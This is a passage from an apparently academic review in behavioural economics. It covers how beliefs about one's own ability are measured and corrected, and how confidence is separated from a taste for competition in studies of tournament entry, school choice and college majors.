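Chance determined the ranks in half of the rounds, and in the other half they depended on how well people would do at puzzles or trivia questions later in the session. The same people faced the same prizes in both conditions, so a general taste for risk would have affected both equally.

More people entered when the ranks depended on skill, and the difference was larger when Camerer and Lovallo had told recruits in advance that skill would matter. People who thought they were good at trivia signed up, then seemed to forget that their rivals had signed up for the same reason, which Camerer and Lovallo call *reference group neglect*. Participants forecast fairly well how many others would enter, so they hadn't simply overlooked the competition. Many expected the average entrant to lose money and entered anyway.

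This is overplacement, so it should reverse when the task looks hard. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a later experiment in which it did, with too few people entering markets that appeared difficult.

People may enter more often when success depends on skill rather than chance simply because they enjoy betting on themselves. Grieco and Hogarth argue that this taste explains the excess entry and that overconfidence plays no role, and they report an experiment that supports their view. Entry rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because people would enter more often either from believing they are more likely to win or from liking skill-based bets.

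### Betting on what one knows

The idea of such a taste comes from *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991). In the paper's first experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between two bets with the same prize. One paid if their answer was right. The other was a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence, so someone who was 75% sure could draw from a bag in which 75 of 100 chips won.

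People's choice between the two bets depended on how confident they were, although they would have had no reason to prefer either if only the chance and the prize mattered. Participants who played for money bet on their own answer 29% of the time when their stated confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or higher. Unpaid participants did so 22% and 69% of the time.

Heath and Tversky propose that people prefer to bet where they feel competent, even when they think the odds are no better. In a further experiment, the researchers separated competence from high odds by asking about long shots, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. People chose their own guess over a lottery with the same odds 61% of the time when they rated their knowledge as high but gave their guess less than a 50% chance, and 36% of the time when they rated their knowledge as low.

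Heath and Tversky recruited students who considered themselves knowledgeable about either politics or football, but not both, and had them rank matched bets on their strong subject, their weak subject and a lottery. The students ranked bets on their strong subject highest. But they were also most overconfident in that subject, so those bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the lotteries.

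Heath and Tversky ran an experiment without any stated probabilities, because people might state lower probabilities than they really believe on subjects they know well, perhaps out of caution. Some students named the smallest sure amount they would accept in place of a bet paying $15 if a claim was true. Other students did the same for a bet paying $15 if the claim was false. Exactly one bet in each pair pays, so the two prices should average $7.50 if people value bets at their expected payout. The average was $7.12 for familiar topics and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones.

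In the clearest case, Stanford students were willing to sell a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates lived on campus for a median of $7.50, and the opposite bet for a median of $10. For a similar claim about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the prices were $3 and $7. The students wanted more for each Stanford bet than for either Las Vegas bet. Probability alone can't explain this, because the chances of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100% for both universities.

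This breaks the simple product of probability and utility. Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people also care about credit and blame. An expert who wins can take credit for it, and one who loses can call it an upset. A novice who wins was lucky, and one who loses looks ignorant. The value of a bet then becomes

p × [U(prize) + credit] + (1 − p) × [U(nothing) − blame]

The amounts of credit and blame depend on how competent the person feels, so beliefs about ability affect the choice by changing both how likely success seems and what success and failure are worth.

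In the previous section, Ruth would swap a chance at 20 euros for a sure 4, so an observer concluded that she put her chance of winning at 20%. If she valued bets as the Stanford students did on average, her 4 euros would mean she believed her chance was about 21% if she felt comfortable with addition and about 25% if she didn't. Money prizes help the observer less than they seemed to, because the prize is only part of what she stands to win. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* warns that for this reason some measured overconfidence may be a liking for bets on oneself, which is a problem for the methods of asking described in the next section.

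Most experiments on this effect mix competence with other features of a bet, such as whether the person controls the outcome. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) separated them and found that feeling competent and disliking unclear odds had separate effects. In one of their experiments, people avoided a bet on their own ability when chance, rather than uncertainty about their ability, made the odds unclear.

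### How people respond to feedback

False beliefs about ability would not last long if people learned efficiently from results. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) tested whether they do, using students who had taken an intelligence quiz. The students estimated their chance of being in the top half. They then received several signals about whether they were, each correct 75% of the time, and updated their estimate after each one. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a good signal and return to 50% if the next one is bad.

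The students changed their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, but they gave good news more weight. Suppose Ruth responds to good news at 60% of the proper strength and to bad news at 40%, with strength measured in log odds. After ten good signals and ten bad ones, a perfect Bayesian is back at 50%, while Ruth is 90% sure that she is in the top half. If she is in the bottom half, three quarters of her signals will be bad and she will eventually find out, but at less than a third of the proper speed.

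The version of *Managing Self-Confidence* that the same researchers published in 2022 reports much weaker biases in a control experiment where nobody's ego was at stake. Many students also preferred not to receive information about their ability, and lower confidence made them more likely to avoid it. So someone like Ruth, who underrates herself, may turn down information that would correct her estimate. She also gets no evidence about her chance of winning from tournaments she doesn't enter.

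Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, notes that studies conflict on whether people favour good or bad news when updating their beliefs, and by how much. Her experiment found a strong bias towards good news, which she attributes to how the news makes people feel. *Belief updating* found no such bias in purely financial beliefs, which people updated in a way close to Bayes' rule.

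People may also favour news that fits what they already think, whether it is good or bad. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *How much do we learn?*, estimated that participants misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior belief. This matters for predicting what people believe about their ability, because a bias towards good news makes everyone more confident over time, whereas a bias towards confirming news would keep an underconfident person underconfident.

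Feedback about one task may not help with the next. Students in Moore and Healy's study saw their own score and another participant's after every quiz, but their judgments did not become steadily more accurate over the eighteen quizzes. Each new quiz could be harder or easier than they expected.

### Explaining away one's own behaviour

People also get feedback from their own behaviour. A smoker who predicts that he will quit, and then doesn't, has evidence that he overrates his self-control. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models a person who never draws that conclusion and changes some other belief instead. He may decide, for example, that smoking helps him concentrate. The paper cites a 2021 study by Fedyk in which the average participant judged other people's impatience almost perfectly but did not recognise his own at all.

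The person in their model remembers what he did but not why. He later reconstructs his reasons by assuming his motives were the ones he would like to have. A version of the model with invented numbers shows how this could lead Ruth to believe that practice is useless.

Suppose practice has a true usefulness of 100, and Ruth starts out believing this. Each evening she gets a fresh impression of its usefulness, averages that impression with her long-standing belief, and multiplies the result by the weight she gives to the future. The product is the number of minutes she practises. She gives the future a weight of 0.6, but thinks she gives it 0.9.

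At first, she expects to practise for 90 minutes and manages 60. She is sure that she cares about the future, so she concludes that practice must have seemed less useful on those evenings than she had thought. She lowers her belief about its usefulness and then practises less, which seems to confirm the lower belief. Her belief stops falling when it reaches 50. Her impressions of the usefulness still average 100, so she practises for 0.6 × 75 = 45 minutes, where 75 is the midpoint of 50 and 100. This matches her prediction, which is 0.9 × 50 = 45 minutes.

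By this point, Ruth predicts her own behaviour perfectly despite holding false beliefs about her patience and about what practice does. Heidhues and colleagues call this *apparent sophistication*. They point out that Ruth would pass the test economists usually use to judge whether someone understands their own impatience, which is whether they predict their behaviour correctly.

Her mistake shows only when something changes. If a coach offers a later reward that adds 20 to the usefulness of practice, she will expect to practise for 18 more minutes but will manage only 12. Heidhues and colleagues see the same pattern among experienced payday-loan borrowers, who misjudged how they would respond to a new incentive. But the evidence for the mechanism is still indirect, because nobody has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication.

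So a false belief about one's own ability can result from a preference one doesn't recognise. Ruth would sincerely say that practice doesn't work for her, and her choices would fit that belief. But correcting the belief would not raise her practice to the 90 minutes she originally expected, because she would still care less about the future than she thinks.

### Where men and women differ in confidence

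Confidence also differs between groups who perform equally well. In *The Gender Gap in Confidence*, Exley and Nielsen (2024) gave online workers a ten-question test in maths and science, then asked them 17 questions about how they had done, paying them for accuracy. Women gave more pessimistic answers on all 17 than men who had done equally well, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. On the main question, 80% of women and 56% of men thought their performance indicated poor skills.

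The gender gap in confidence doesn't extend to every kind of task. In *No gender difference in confidence or metacognitive ability in perceptual decision-making*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combined ten datasets with 1,887 people who had made simple visual judgments, such as which of two displays had more dots, and rated their confidence in them. Men and women were about equally confident, and their confidence tracked their accuracy equally well. Xue and colleagues also cite an experiment with four kinds of task, in which men were most clearly the more confident group when judging the size of countries' economies, and another study in which women were more confident about their literacy skills. They conclude that such gaps are probably specific to particular subjects.

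Observers who know about a confidence gap may still not correct for it. Exley and Nielsen asked other participants, acting as evaluators, to guess how likely a worker was to have done poorly. The true rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points, and the evaluators at first guessed a difference of about 4. They also expected women to be less confident than men with similar results, but after learning how the two groups had rated themselves, they guessed a difference of 10.5 points. Reminding them about confidence first didn't help. Showing them what Bayes' rule implied from their own stated beliefs removed much of the error.

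An observer who measures a person's overconfidence on one task, instead of relying on group averages, may not be able to apply the same correction to other tasks. Li (2024) tested the same people on baseball forecasts, abstract reasoning puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks. Overprecision may be more stable, but the result depended on how Li measured it.

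Errors in people's beliefs about their ability vary with the task, the person and the feedback they have had, so they don't average out as random errors do. A hard test discourages most people who take it from competing, and watching more of them would only make an observer more certain, mistakenly, that people dislike competing.

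## Asking people what they can do, and correcting them

Since no general correction for overconfidence fits everyone, an observer can instead measure what a particular person believes about a particular task. Suppose Ruth says that she has a 20% chance of winning the tournament, and Peter says that he has a 40% chance. The observer then raises the prize until each of them agrees to enter. Ruth enters once winning pays more than 25 euros, and Peter once it pays more than 22.50. At the switching point, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, so

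believed chance × prize − distaste for competing = piece rate

With a piece rate of 5 euros, Ruth's distaste is 0.2 × 25 − 5 = 0 euros, and Peter's is 0.4 × 22.50 − 5 = 4 euros. The stated belief supplies one of the equation's two unknowns, so only the preference is left to estimate.

Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, recalls that economists rarely collected data on expectations before about 1990 and taught their students to believe what people do, not what they say. Sociologists did ask people about their expectations, but mostly had them answer in words. The General Social Survey, a large American survey, asks people whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their job. Two people who both answer "fairly likely" may have quite different chances in mind. A percentage is easier to compare and can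 be used directly in the expected utility formula. But Manski notes that many people round their answers, that some may have no precise probability in mind, and that some may mix up what they believe with what they want, in which case their answers would not separate the two.

### The crossover method

People lose nothing by answering an ordinary survey question carelessly, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. But it is difficult to do this without accidentally measuring the person's attitude to risk. Suppose the experimenter asks for the smallest sure amount someone would take in place of a chance to win 20 euros. If the person's utility is the square root of the money and they believe they have a 40% chance of winning, they will answer 3.20 euros. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that they believe their chance is 16%.

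The *crossover method*, also known as matching probabilities, replaces the sure amount with a lottery for the same prize. Van Veldhuizen took it from *Managing Self-Confidence* and used it in his Berlin tournament experiment. Participants compared two ways of getting 2 euros:

- 2 euros if they win the tournament
- 2 euros with probability r

Participants stated the chance of winning, r, at which they would be indifferent between playing a lottery and receiving 2 euros if their score won the tournament. The computer then drew a number between 0 and 100% at random. If the number was higher than r, the participant played a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they received the 2 euros if their score won the tournament. *Explaining the BDM* presents the same idea as a list of 100 choices. Each choice is between a prize if some event occurs and a given chance of the same prize, which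 starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time. The chance at which a person switches to the lottery is how likely they believe the event is.

Only an honest report always gives people the option they prefer. Suppose Ruth believes she has a 20% chance of success but reports 40%. If the computer draws 30%, she has to bet on herself when she would prefer a lottery with a 30% chance of winning. If she instead reports 10% and the computer draws 15%, she gets a lottery with a 15% chance when she would prefer to bet on herself.

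The cost of a wrong report is easy to calculate. Write π for the person's believed chance. With probability r, they bet on themselves and win with chance π. With probability 1 − r, they get a lottery, whose chance of winning is on average halfway between r and 1. Their overall chance of the prize is therefore

r × π + (1 − r) × (1 + r) / 2 = r × π + (1 − r²) / 2

| Reported chance | Ruth's chance of the prize (believes 20%) | Peter's chance of the prize (believes 40%) |
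|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 52% | 56% |
| 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 60% | 44% | 56% |

Each of them has the best chance of winning if they tell the truth. A wrong report lowers that chance by half the square of the error, so an error of 20 percentage points lowers it by 2 points, and an error of 10 lowers it by half a point. With a prize of 2 euros, half a point is worth one cent. People who care only about money should report honestly, but they have little reason to think hard about getting their report right to within a few points.

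Risk aversion doesn't distort the answer because there are only two possible payments, 2 euros or nothing. However cautious people are, if they prefer 2 euros to nothing, they will want a higher chance of getting them. Simpler *scoring rules* pay people more the closer their stated probability comes to what happens. Because the size of the payment varies under these rules, a cautious person may misstate their probability to make the payment more predictable.

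### What can still distort the answer

The taste for betting on oneself, described in the previous section, can also distort the crossover method. Someone with this taste may report a higher chance of success than they believe they have, because a higher report makes them more likely to bet on themselves.

*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* measured how much this inflates reports. In the experiment, 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich stated their chance of scoring in the top half on a logic quiz. One group used the ordinary crossover method. For the other group, a bet on their own earlier performance in a memory task replaced the lottery, with the odds adjusted to match. These students bet on themselves whatever they reported, so a taste for doing so gave them no reason to exaggerate.

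The average report was 64.21% with the ordinary method and 54.54% with the new one. The two groups came from the same pool of students, so their true beliefs should have been about the same. The researchers conclude that the ordinary method inflated reports by about 18% of the true belief. Since only half of people can be in the top half, the ordinary method would have shown overconfidence of 14.21 percentage points, of which at least 68% came from motives other than money. The remaining 4.54 points may not all be overconfidence either, because some people like saying good things about themselves, and the new method does not remove that motive.

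Exaggeration of this size distorts estimates of preferences. Suppose someone believes they have a 40% chance of winning a tournament, reports 47%, and declines to enter. An observer who trusts the report would infer a distaste for competing worth more than 4.40 euros, instead of more than 3.

Participants may also be confused, since it takes some thought to see why answering honestly is their best strategy. The researchers made their participants answer five questions about the rules correctly before continuing. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared two versions of the method among people who might not understand it. In one, participants declared a number, and in the other, the "clock" version, the lottery's chance of winning rose step by step until they preferred the lottery. The clock version measured beliefs more accurately, partly because more people followed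 the best strategy.

Asking people about their beliefs might also change their choices. Van Veldhuizen had his 140 participants choose between the piece rate and the tournament twice, the second time just after stating their chance of winning. Tournament entry rose from 59% to 67% among men and from 27% to 34% among women. Participants had also done another round of sums by then, so asking about their chances may not have caused the increase.

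### Beliefs that go together with tastes

Even an accurate measure of belief doesn't isolate preference if the two tend to go together. A student who loves economics may also expect to be good at it and to earn well from it. An analyst who compares students and measures their expectations, but not their love of the subject, will overestimate how much expectations affect their choices.

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, dealt with this problem by changing students' expectations. They asked undergraduates at New York University how able they thought they were in each field, what they would expect to earn after majoring in it, and how likely they were to graduate in it. They then gave the students accurate information about the people who had taken each major, such as their earnings, and asked again. In their model, the value of a major is

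taste for the major + α × ln(perceived ability in it) + expected value of life after graduating in it

where α is the weight on ability, and the last term includes the student's beliefs about future earnings, work and marriage. Tastes stay the same between the two rounds of questions, so they drop out when the analyst looks only at changes. If a student learns that economists earn more than she thought and her chance of majoring in economics hardly moves, earnings matter little to her, however much she wanted to study economics to begin with.

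Perceived ability and expected earnings both affected the choice of major, but tastes mattered most. A 10% rise in the earnings students expected from a major in a given period increased their chance of choosing it by only 0.3% to 0.7%, which would raise a 30% chance to about 30.1% or 30.2%. Earnings seemed to matter much more when Wiswall and Zafar used only the first round of answers, which meant comparing different students with each other. To separate the effect of beliefs from that of taste, they needed a change in students' beliefs as well as a measure of them.

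The taste term in this model includes everything that does not change between the two rounds, not only preference. A student in her third year may stay with her major because switching would require another year of courses. Wiswall and Zafar found that older students responded less to expected earnings, which they attribute to the difficulty of switching. Their method also assumes that the information changes only beliefs. If news of high salaries makes a subject seem more prestigious to a student who cares about prestige, part of her response will come from a change in how attractive she finds the subject. The study also relied on students' forecasts of their major, since most had not yet graduated.

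The belief being measured also has to be about an ability that matters for the choice. Reuben, Wiswall and Zafar (2013), in *Preferences and Biases in Educational Choices and Labor Market Expectations*, had students at one university add up two-digit numbers, then measured how much they overestimated their rank in a group of four and how much they liked competing. Within the same major, women expected to earn 19% less than men at age 30, and the two measures together explained about 18% of the gap. But neither measure was related to which major the students chose.

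Reuben and colleagues suggest that sorting majors into three broad groups may have concealed differences between narrower subjects. Their results also allow a simpler explanation, because confident students expected to earn more in every group of majors. A belief that raises the value of every option by a similar amount gives no reason to choose one over another. An analyst explaining a choice between subjects needs to measure how good the student thinks she is at each one, as Wiswall and Zafar did, because general confidence is a poor substitute.

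### Families who misjudge their chances of admission

In school choice, the analyst usually sees each family's ranked list of schools. Whether the list shows what the family wants depends on how the district uses it. Suppose a family values a place at Hill School at 10, a place at Park School at 6, and a place at the school it would otherwise get at 0. Hill and Park both fill up with children whose families listed them first. The family is sure of a place at Park if it lists Park first, but thinks it has only a 50% chance at Hill if it lists Hill first. Listing Hill first is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than the 6 it gets from listing Park first, so it lists Park first.

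If the family's true chance at Hill was 80%, listing Hill would have been worth 8, so not listing it was a mistake. An analyst who assumes the family knew its chances will instead infer that 0.8 times the value of Hill is less than 6, and therefore that Hill is worth less than 7.5 to the family.

Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, studied a school choice system in New Haven, Connecticut, that rewarded this kind of strategy. They surveyed parents about their preferences and their beliefs about admission, and combined the answers with the district's application records. The parents' beliefs differed from their true chances of admission and helped to predict their choices. These beliefs were partly about a lottery, since the district allocated places in popular schools at random, but they affect choices in the same way as beliefs about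 ability.

Kapor and colleagues then asked whether families would be better off under *deferred acceptance*, a procedure in which families do best by listing schools in their true order of preference. They found that families would be better off with the parents' measured beliefs in the model, but not under the assumption that parents knew their chances. An assumption that looks like a technical convenience therefore reversed the advice to the district. A strategic system has an advantage if everyone knows the odds, because families can show how much they want a school by taking a risk to get it, but families who misjudge the odds take the wrong risks.

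Under deferred acceptance, the family in the example would list Hill first whatever it believed about its chances. But beliefs can still influence which schools it lists. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues point out in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that finding out about schools takes effort, so a family that is too sure of a place may stop looking early and leave out a school it would have liked. They found that live feedback on admission chances helped applicants search more effectively. So even if a family ranks the schools on its list in its true order of preference, the list may not show how much it would have liked the schools it left out.

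### Telling students their scores

A more direct way to test whether a belief about ability affects choices is to correct the belief and see whether the choices change. Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana did this in *Perceived Ability and School Choices*, which studies Mexico City, where students rank up to 20 public high schools before taking the admission exam. Students are then assigned in order of their scores, each to the school they ranked highest among those with places left. They therefore gain little by leaving a school off the list for fear of rejection, but their view of their own ability may still affect which kind of school they think would suit them.

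In the experiment, 2,493 applicants from 90 middle schools in poor neighbourhoods took a three-hour mock exam. In 44 of the schools, chosen at random, a surveyor met each student privately one or two weeks later and showed them a graph comparing their score with the average for their class and the average for all applicants in the previous year. Students in the other 46 schools did not learn their scores. Both groups got the same practice from the mock exam, so any difference in their choices should come from the feedback.

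More than 80% of the students had overestimated their performance. Feedback closed about half of the gap between their expected and actual scores. Feedback also made students with good scores more likely to go to academic schools, and less likely to go to technical or vocational ones, than similar students who had no feedback. Among low achievers, feedback raised the share who graduated on time by 5.4 percentage points, although this estimate is imprecise.

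In *Learning About Oneself*, an early version of the study, Bobba and Frisancho (2016) describe the feedback as shifting students' stated preferences over types of school, which is the standard term in economics for such rankings. But the feedback gave students no new information about the schools. If a student's ranking changes when she learns her own score, it depended partly on her beliefs about her ability, not only on what she wanted. The feedback also made students more certain of how able they were, which could affect their choices even if their best guess stayed the same.

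Students who keep to their original choice after feedback don't necessarily dislike competing, because the feedback removed only half of the error in students' beliefs on average. Suppose a contestant thinks she has a 5% chance of winning the tournament when her true chance is 40%. If the feedback moves her belief halfway, to 22.5%, she will expect to win 4.50 euros and still prefer the piece rate of 5 euros. Like Peter, she turns down the tournament after hearing the truth, but she has no distaste for competing. To avoid confusing the two cases, an observer can measure her belief again after the feedback, as the Mexico City researchers did, instead of assuming that she fully believed it.

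The experiment shows how feedback changes a group's choices, but it doesn't reveal any one student's preferences, because nobody can observe the same student choosing both with and without feedback. Bobba and colleagues therefore used the experiment to estimate how preferences vary among applicants, and simulated what would happen if everyone in the city received feedback. In the simulation, the share of applicants who got into the school they most preferred rose from 17% to 25%. But places are limited, and the benefits were uneven. Better-off applicants moved away from the elite schools, and some poorer applicants with high scores took the places they wanted there but became 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to graduate on time.

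### Why a self-rating is more than a belief

Many surveys ask people whether they are good at something, rather than asking for probabilities. Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, show that the answers reflect more than beliefs about performance. They gave online workers a test of 20 questions in maths and science, and asked them to rate several statements about their performance from 0 to 100. They then told the workers how many questions they had got right and how they compared with 100 other people. The workers had to repeat their score correctly before rating the statements again.

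The table shows how many points lower women rated themselves than men with the same score, averaged over several versions of the experiment. The averages after feedback also include some workers who learned their score before rating anything.

| Statement | Gap before feedback | Gap after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| I performed well on the test | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| I would apply for a job that needs this skill | 17.3 | 15.1 |
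| I would succeed in such a job | 16.1 | 15.6 |

Beliefs about the score explain some of the first gap. Women had answered slightly more questions correctly than men (9.94 against 9.34 on average) but thought they had answered fewer (8.77 against 11.05). Once everyone knew their score, this difference in belief was gone, but most of the gap in ratings remained.

The gap between men's and women's self-ratings was just as large when nobody else saw the ratings as in versions where another participant, acting as an employer, used one of them to decide pay. So it does not seem to come from men boasting more to earn more. Men and women also had similar ideas of what counts as a good score. When they rated another worker who had got the same score as they had, there was no gap on the first statement and only a small one on the other two. There was also no gap when people rated themselves on a test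 of verbal skills.

There is no correct answer to whether 12 out of 20 is a good performance. Someone who rates her performance at 40 may think she scored badly, or she may know her score and hold herself to a higher standard. If an analyst enters both cases in a choice model as low confidence, the model will treat the second person's standard as a mistaken belief and wrongly predict that telling her the score will change her mind. It would be better to ask how many questions she thinks she got right, or how likely she is to beat three others, because the analyst can check those answers.

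The statement about succeeding in a job is harder to interpret. A 20-question test doesn't settle how well someone would do at work, so men and women who know their scores may still have different beliefs about their ability. Part of the remaining gap could therefore be a difference in belief that this kind of feedback couldn't correct.

### Combining what people say with what they do

Researchers can also ask people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. If someone asked Ruth and Peter whether they would enter the tournament with a 40% chance of winning, Ruth would say yes and Peter no. The question gives both the same chance of winning, so their answers differ only because their tastes do. Economists have long distrusted such answers because people often don't do what they say they would, a discrepancy known as *hypothetical bias*.

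One way to use people's answers is to assume that they match real choices apart from some specific difference. Some researchers have attributed the whole discrepancy to people having wrong information when they answered. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, assume much less. They use the answers to find similar people, then look at what those people actually do.

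Their example is a survey that asks job-seekers how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One person says 90% for every job. Another says 90% if the pay is high and 10% if it isn't. Both may be exaggerating, but they clearly differ in how much they care about pay. If the researcher then compares people who gave the same set of answers but in fact received different offers, differences in character should no longer distort the comparison. In general, the share of people who would make a choice in situation x is

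average, over all sets of answers, of the share who make that choice among people who gave those answers and are in situation x

The average weights each set of answers by its share of the whole population. This works only if people who differ in the hidden traits that link their situations to their choices also answer differently, and if some people with each set of answers are in situation x. If the survey and the data on choices cover different people, the researcher can't match answers to choices, and the method gives only a range.

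Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. In 2016, a group of respondents under 65 gave their chances of working in two years' time if they were in good health and if they were in poor health. Their answers implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from their actual health and work in 2018 was smaller, and adjusting for their earlier answers hardly changed it. The gap between the two estimates seems to come more from people mispredicting their own behaviour than from hidden differences between the healthy and the sick.

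The method holds people's hidden traits constant without identifying them. Applied to the tournament, it could estimate how many people would enter after feedback, but it wouldn't distinguish Ruth from Peter unless the survey stated the chance of winning in each scenario. Respondents would also have to accept that chance, and Ruth may find it hard to imagine being twice as likely to win as she thinks.

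## Tournament experiments: taste for competition or confidence

Economists have worked on Ruth and Peter's problem for almost twenty years, mostly by asking why men enter laboratory tournaments more often than women who perform equally well. Some think men like competing more, while others think men are only more confident and more willing to take risks. Researchers have tested this attempt to separate a preference from a belief about ability more than any other, and their answer has changed with the method.

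### The original experiment

Niederle and Vesterlund seated 40 men and 40 women at the University of Pittsburgh in groups of two men and two women. Everyone did sums for 50 cents per correct answer, then did more in a compulsory tournament for 2 dollars per correct answer. For a third round, participants chose between the two schemes. They knew their own scores but not how they compared with the rest of their group. At the end, they guessed their rank in the compulsory tournament and earned a dollar if they were right.

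Men solved 12.1 problems on average in the compulsory tournament and women 11.8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the tournament for the third round. Many of these choices cost money. Someone who solved 14 problems had about a 47% chance of winning, so the tournament was worth about $13 on average, against $7 for the piece rate. Among participants who solved at least 14, eight of the twelve women and three of the twelve men turned the tournament down. Someone who solved 11 had less than a 6% chance of winning, but 11 of the 18 men and 5 of the 17 women at or below that score entered.

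Confidence was an obvious possible explanation for the gender gap in tournament entry, because 75% of the men and 43% of the women thought they had ranked first of four. But even among those who thought so, about 80% of the men entered, compared with about 50% of the women.

Niederle and Vesterlund therefore added another choice. Participants could enter their piece-rate score in a tournament against the others' piece-rate scores. Nobody had to perform again, so the thrill or fear of competing should have had little effect, while confidence and caution about risk should have mattered as before. The tournament was chosen by 55% of the men and 25% of the women. Among people with the same score and the same guessed rank, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points and not statistically significant.

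The researchers then estimated how much less likely women were to enter the real tournament than men with the same scores, controlling for more factors each time.

| Held constant | Gap in entry |
|---|---|
| Scores | 37.9 points |
| Scores and guessed rank | 27.8 points |
| Scores, guessed rank and the choice about the old score | 16.2 points |

The last figure is 43% of the first. Niederle and Vesterlund concluded that men and women differ in how much they like competing. Many later experimenters reasoned the same way. In the experiments van Veldhuizen reviewed, holding confidence and risk attitude constant removed 31% of the gap on average, and the experimenters attributed the other 69% to competitiveness.

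### How noise in a belief measure can pass for a taste

The *residual*, which is what remains after such adjustments, measures taste only if the adjustments captured all of people's confidence and caution. A guessed rank captures confidence poorly. One person may say "first" because she thinks she has a 35% chance of winning and a smaller chance of each other rank, while another may say it because he is 90% sure. If the men who say "first" are surer of it than the women who do, they will enter the tournament more often without liking competition any better.

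Carelessness and rounding add error, and even random error inflates the residual. Suppose men and women have identical tastes, and entry depends only on true confidence, C. If each extra unit of C raises the chance of entering by b, and men's average C is higher than women's by Δ, the whole gap in entry is b × Δ.

The experimenter doesn't see C, only a noisy measure of it:

X = C + random error

Among people of the same sex, let λ be the share of the variation in X that comes from C. If two women's measures differ by one unit, their true confidence differs by only λ units on average, because the rest is error. The experimenter who compares them therefore finds that a unit of measured confidence raises entry by λ × b, which is too little. Errors cancel out in averages, so the measured difference between men and women is still Δ. The experimenter attributes λ × b × Δ to confidence and is left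 with

residual gap = (1 − λ) × b × Δ

If 40% of the variation in measured confidence is noise, controlling for it leaves 40% of a gap caused entirely by confidence, and this remainder looks like a difference in taste for competition. In this simple model, a residual of 43%, like Niederle and Vesterlund's, could appear without any difference in taste.

A larger sample doesn't help, because its size doesn't appear in the formula. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015) showed this with simulated data in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2019. In the simulation, people's attitude to risk influences both how much they gamble and whether they take up dangerous sports, but gambling has no effect on sport. With 100 people, gambling seemed to have a statistically significant effect once error made up about a third of the variation in measured risk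 attitude. With 1,000 people, 10 to 15% was enough, so more data would make researchers more confident in a false result. Gillen and colleagues estimate that error accounts for 30 to 40% of the variation in ordinary laboratory measures of risk attitude.

### Measuring confidence many times

Measuring the same trait repeatedly does help. If the errors are independent, averaging k measures divides the variance of the error by k. A single measure that is 40% noise leaves 40% of the effect in the residual, two such measures leave 25%, and four leave 14%. Averaging does not remove the error of someone who talks herself down in every answer, because she makes the same error each time.

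Gillen and colleagues applied this remedy at Caltech, where about nine in ten undergraduates had answered their paid surveys. The surveys included several measures of risk attitude and several of overconfidence. The overconfidence questions asked students, for example, how many puzzles they thought they had solved, how they thought they ranked, and how sure they were of their guesses about the number of jellybeans in a jar. The researchers then ran a shortened version of the tournament experiment, in which 40.4% of the men and 21.4% of the women chose to compete.

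| Held constant (783 students) | Gap in entry |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 points |
| Performance and guessed rank | 13 points |
| The same, allowing for effects that are not straight lines | 11 points |
| Also one measure of risk attitude and one of overconfidence | 11 points |
| A different pair of measures instead | 4.8 points |
| All 18 measures | 5.0 points |

The two pairs of measures in the middle of the table show that adjusting for beliefs can be inadequate even when the measures used predict behaviour. Both measures in the first pair predicted entry, so an experimenter who had collected only those would have had good reason to think that risk attitude and overconfidence were controlled for. Yet adjusting for them left the gap unchanged, while adjusting for the second pair more than halved it.

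Gillen and colleagues conclude that confidence and risk attitude explain the gap well. Much of the later fall in the gap came from the measures of risk attitude. When they reanalysed Niederle and Vesterlund's data, allowing for noise in the choice about the old score, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

The final estimate of 5 points has a standard error of 3.4, so the data are consistent with no gap, but also with a gap of 11 points, more than half of the original 19.

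### Replacing the tournament with a lottery

Van Veldhuizen instead removed the competition from the choice itself. His participants first stated their chance of winning by the crossover method. Later they filled in a list of 20 choices between a sure payment and a lottery. The sure payment was 0.50 euros for each problem they had solved in the compulsory tournament. The lottery paid 2 euros for each of those problems, with a chance of winning that ranged from 5% to 100% across the list. He used three rows from each person's list.

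The most important row is the one where the lottery's chance equals the person's own believed chance of winning the tournament. That lottery offers the same money as the tournament, at what the person believes are the same odds, but without rivals. Ruth, who thinks she has a 20% chance, refuses it as she refused the tournament, because it is worth 4 euros and the sure payment is 5. Peter also refused the tournament, but he accepts a 40% lottery, which is worth 8 euros to him now that he doesn't have to compete.

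In the tournament, 67% of the men and 34% of the women took the risky option. When a lottery replaced the tournament, 69% of the men and 31% of the women took it. If women had entered the tournament less because they disliked competing, the gap between men and women should have been smaller in the lottery.

Another row removes the difference in confidence between men and women. Van Veldhuizen ranked each sex from most to least confident and gave each man a lottery with the odds of winning that the woman at the same rank believed she had. The last row uses each person's true odds, the chance that their score would beat those of three randomly chosen participants. Ruth's true odds are 40%, and at those odds she accepts the lottery.

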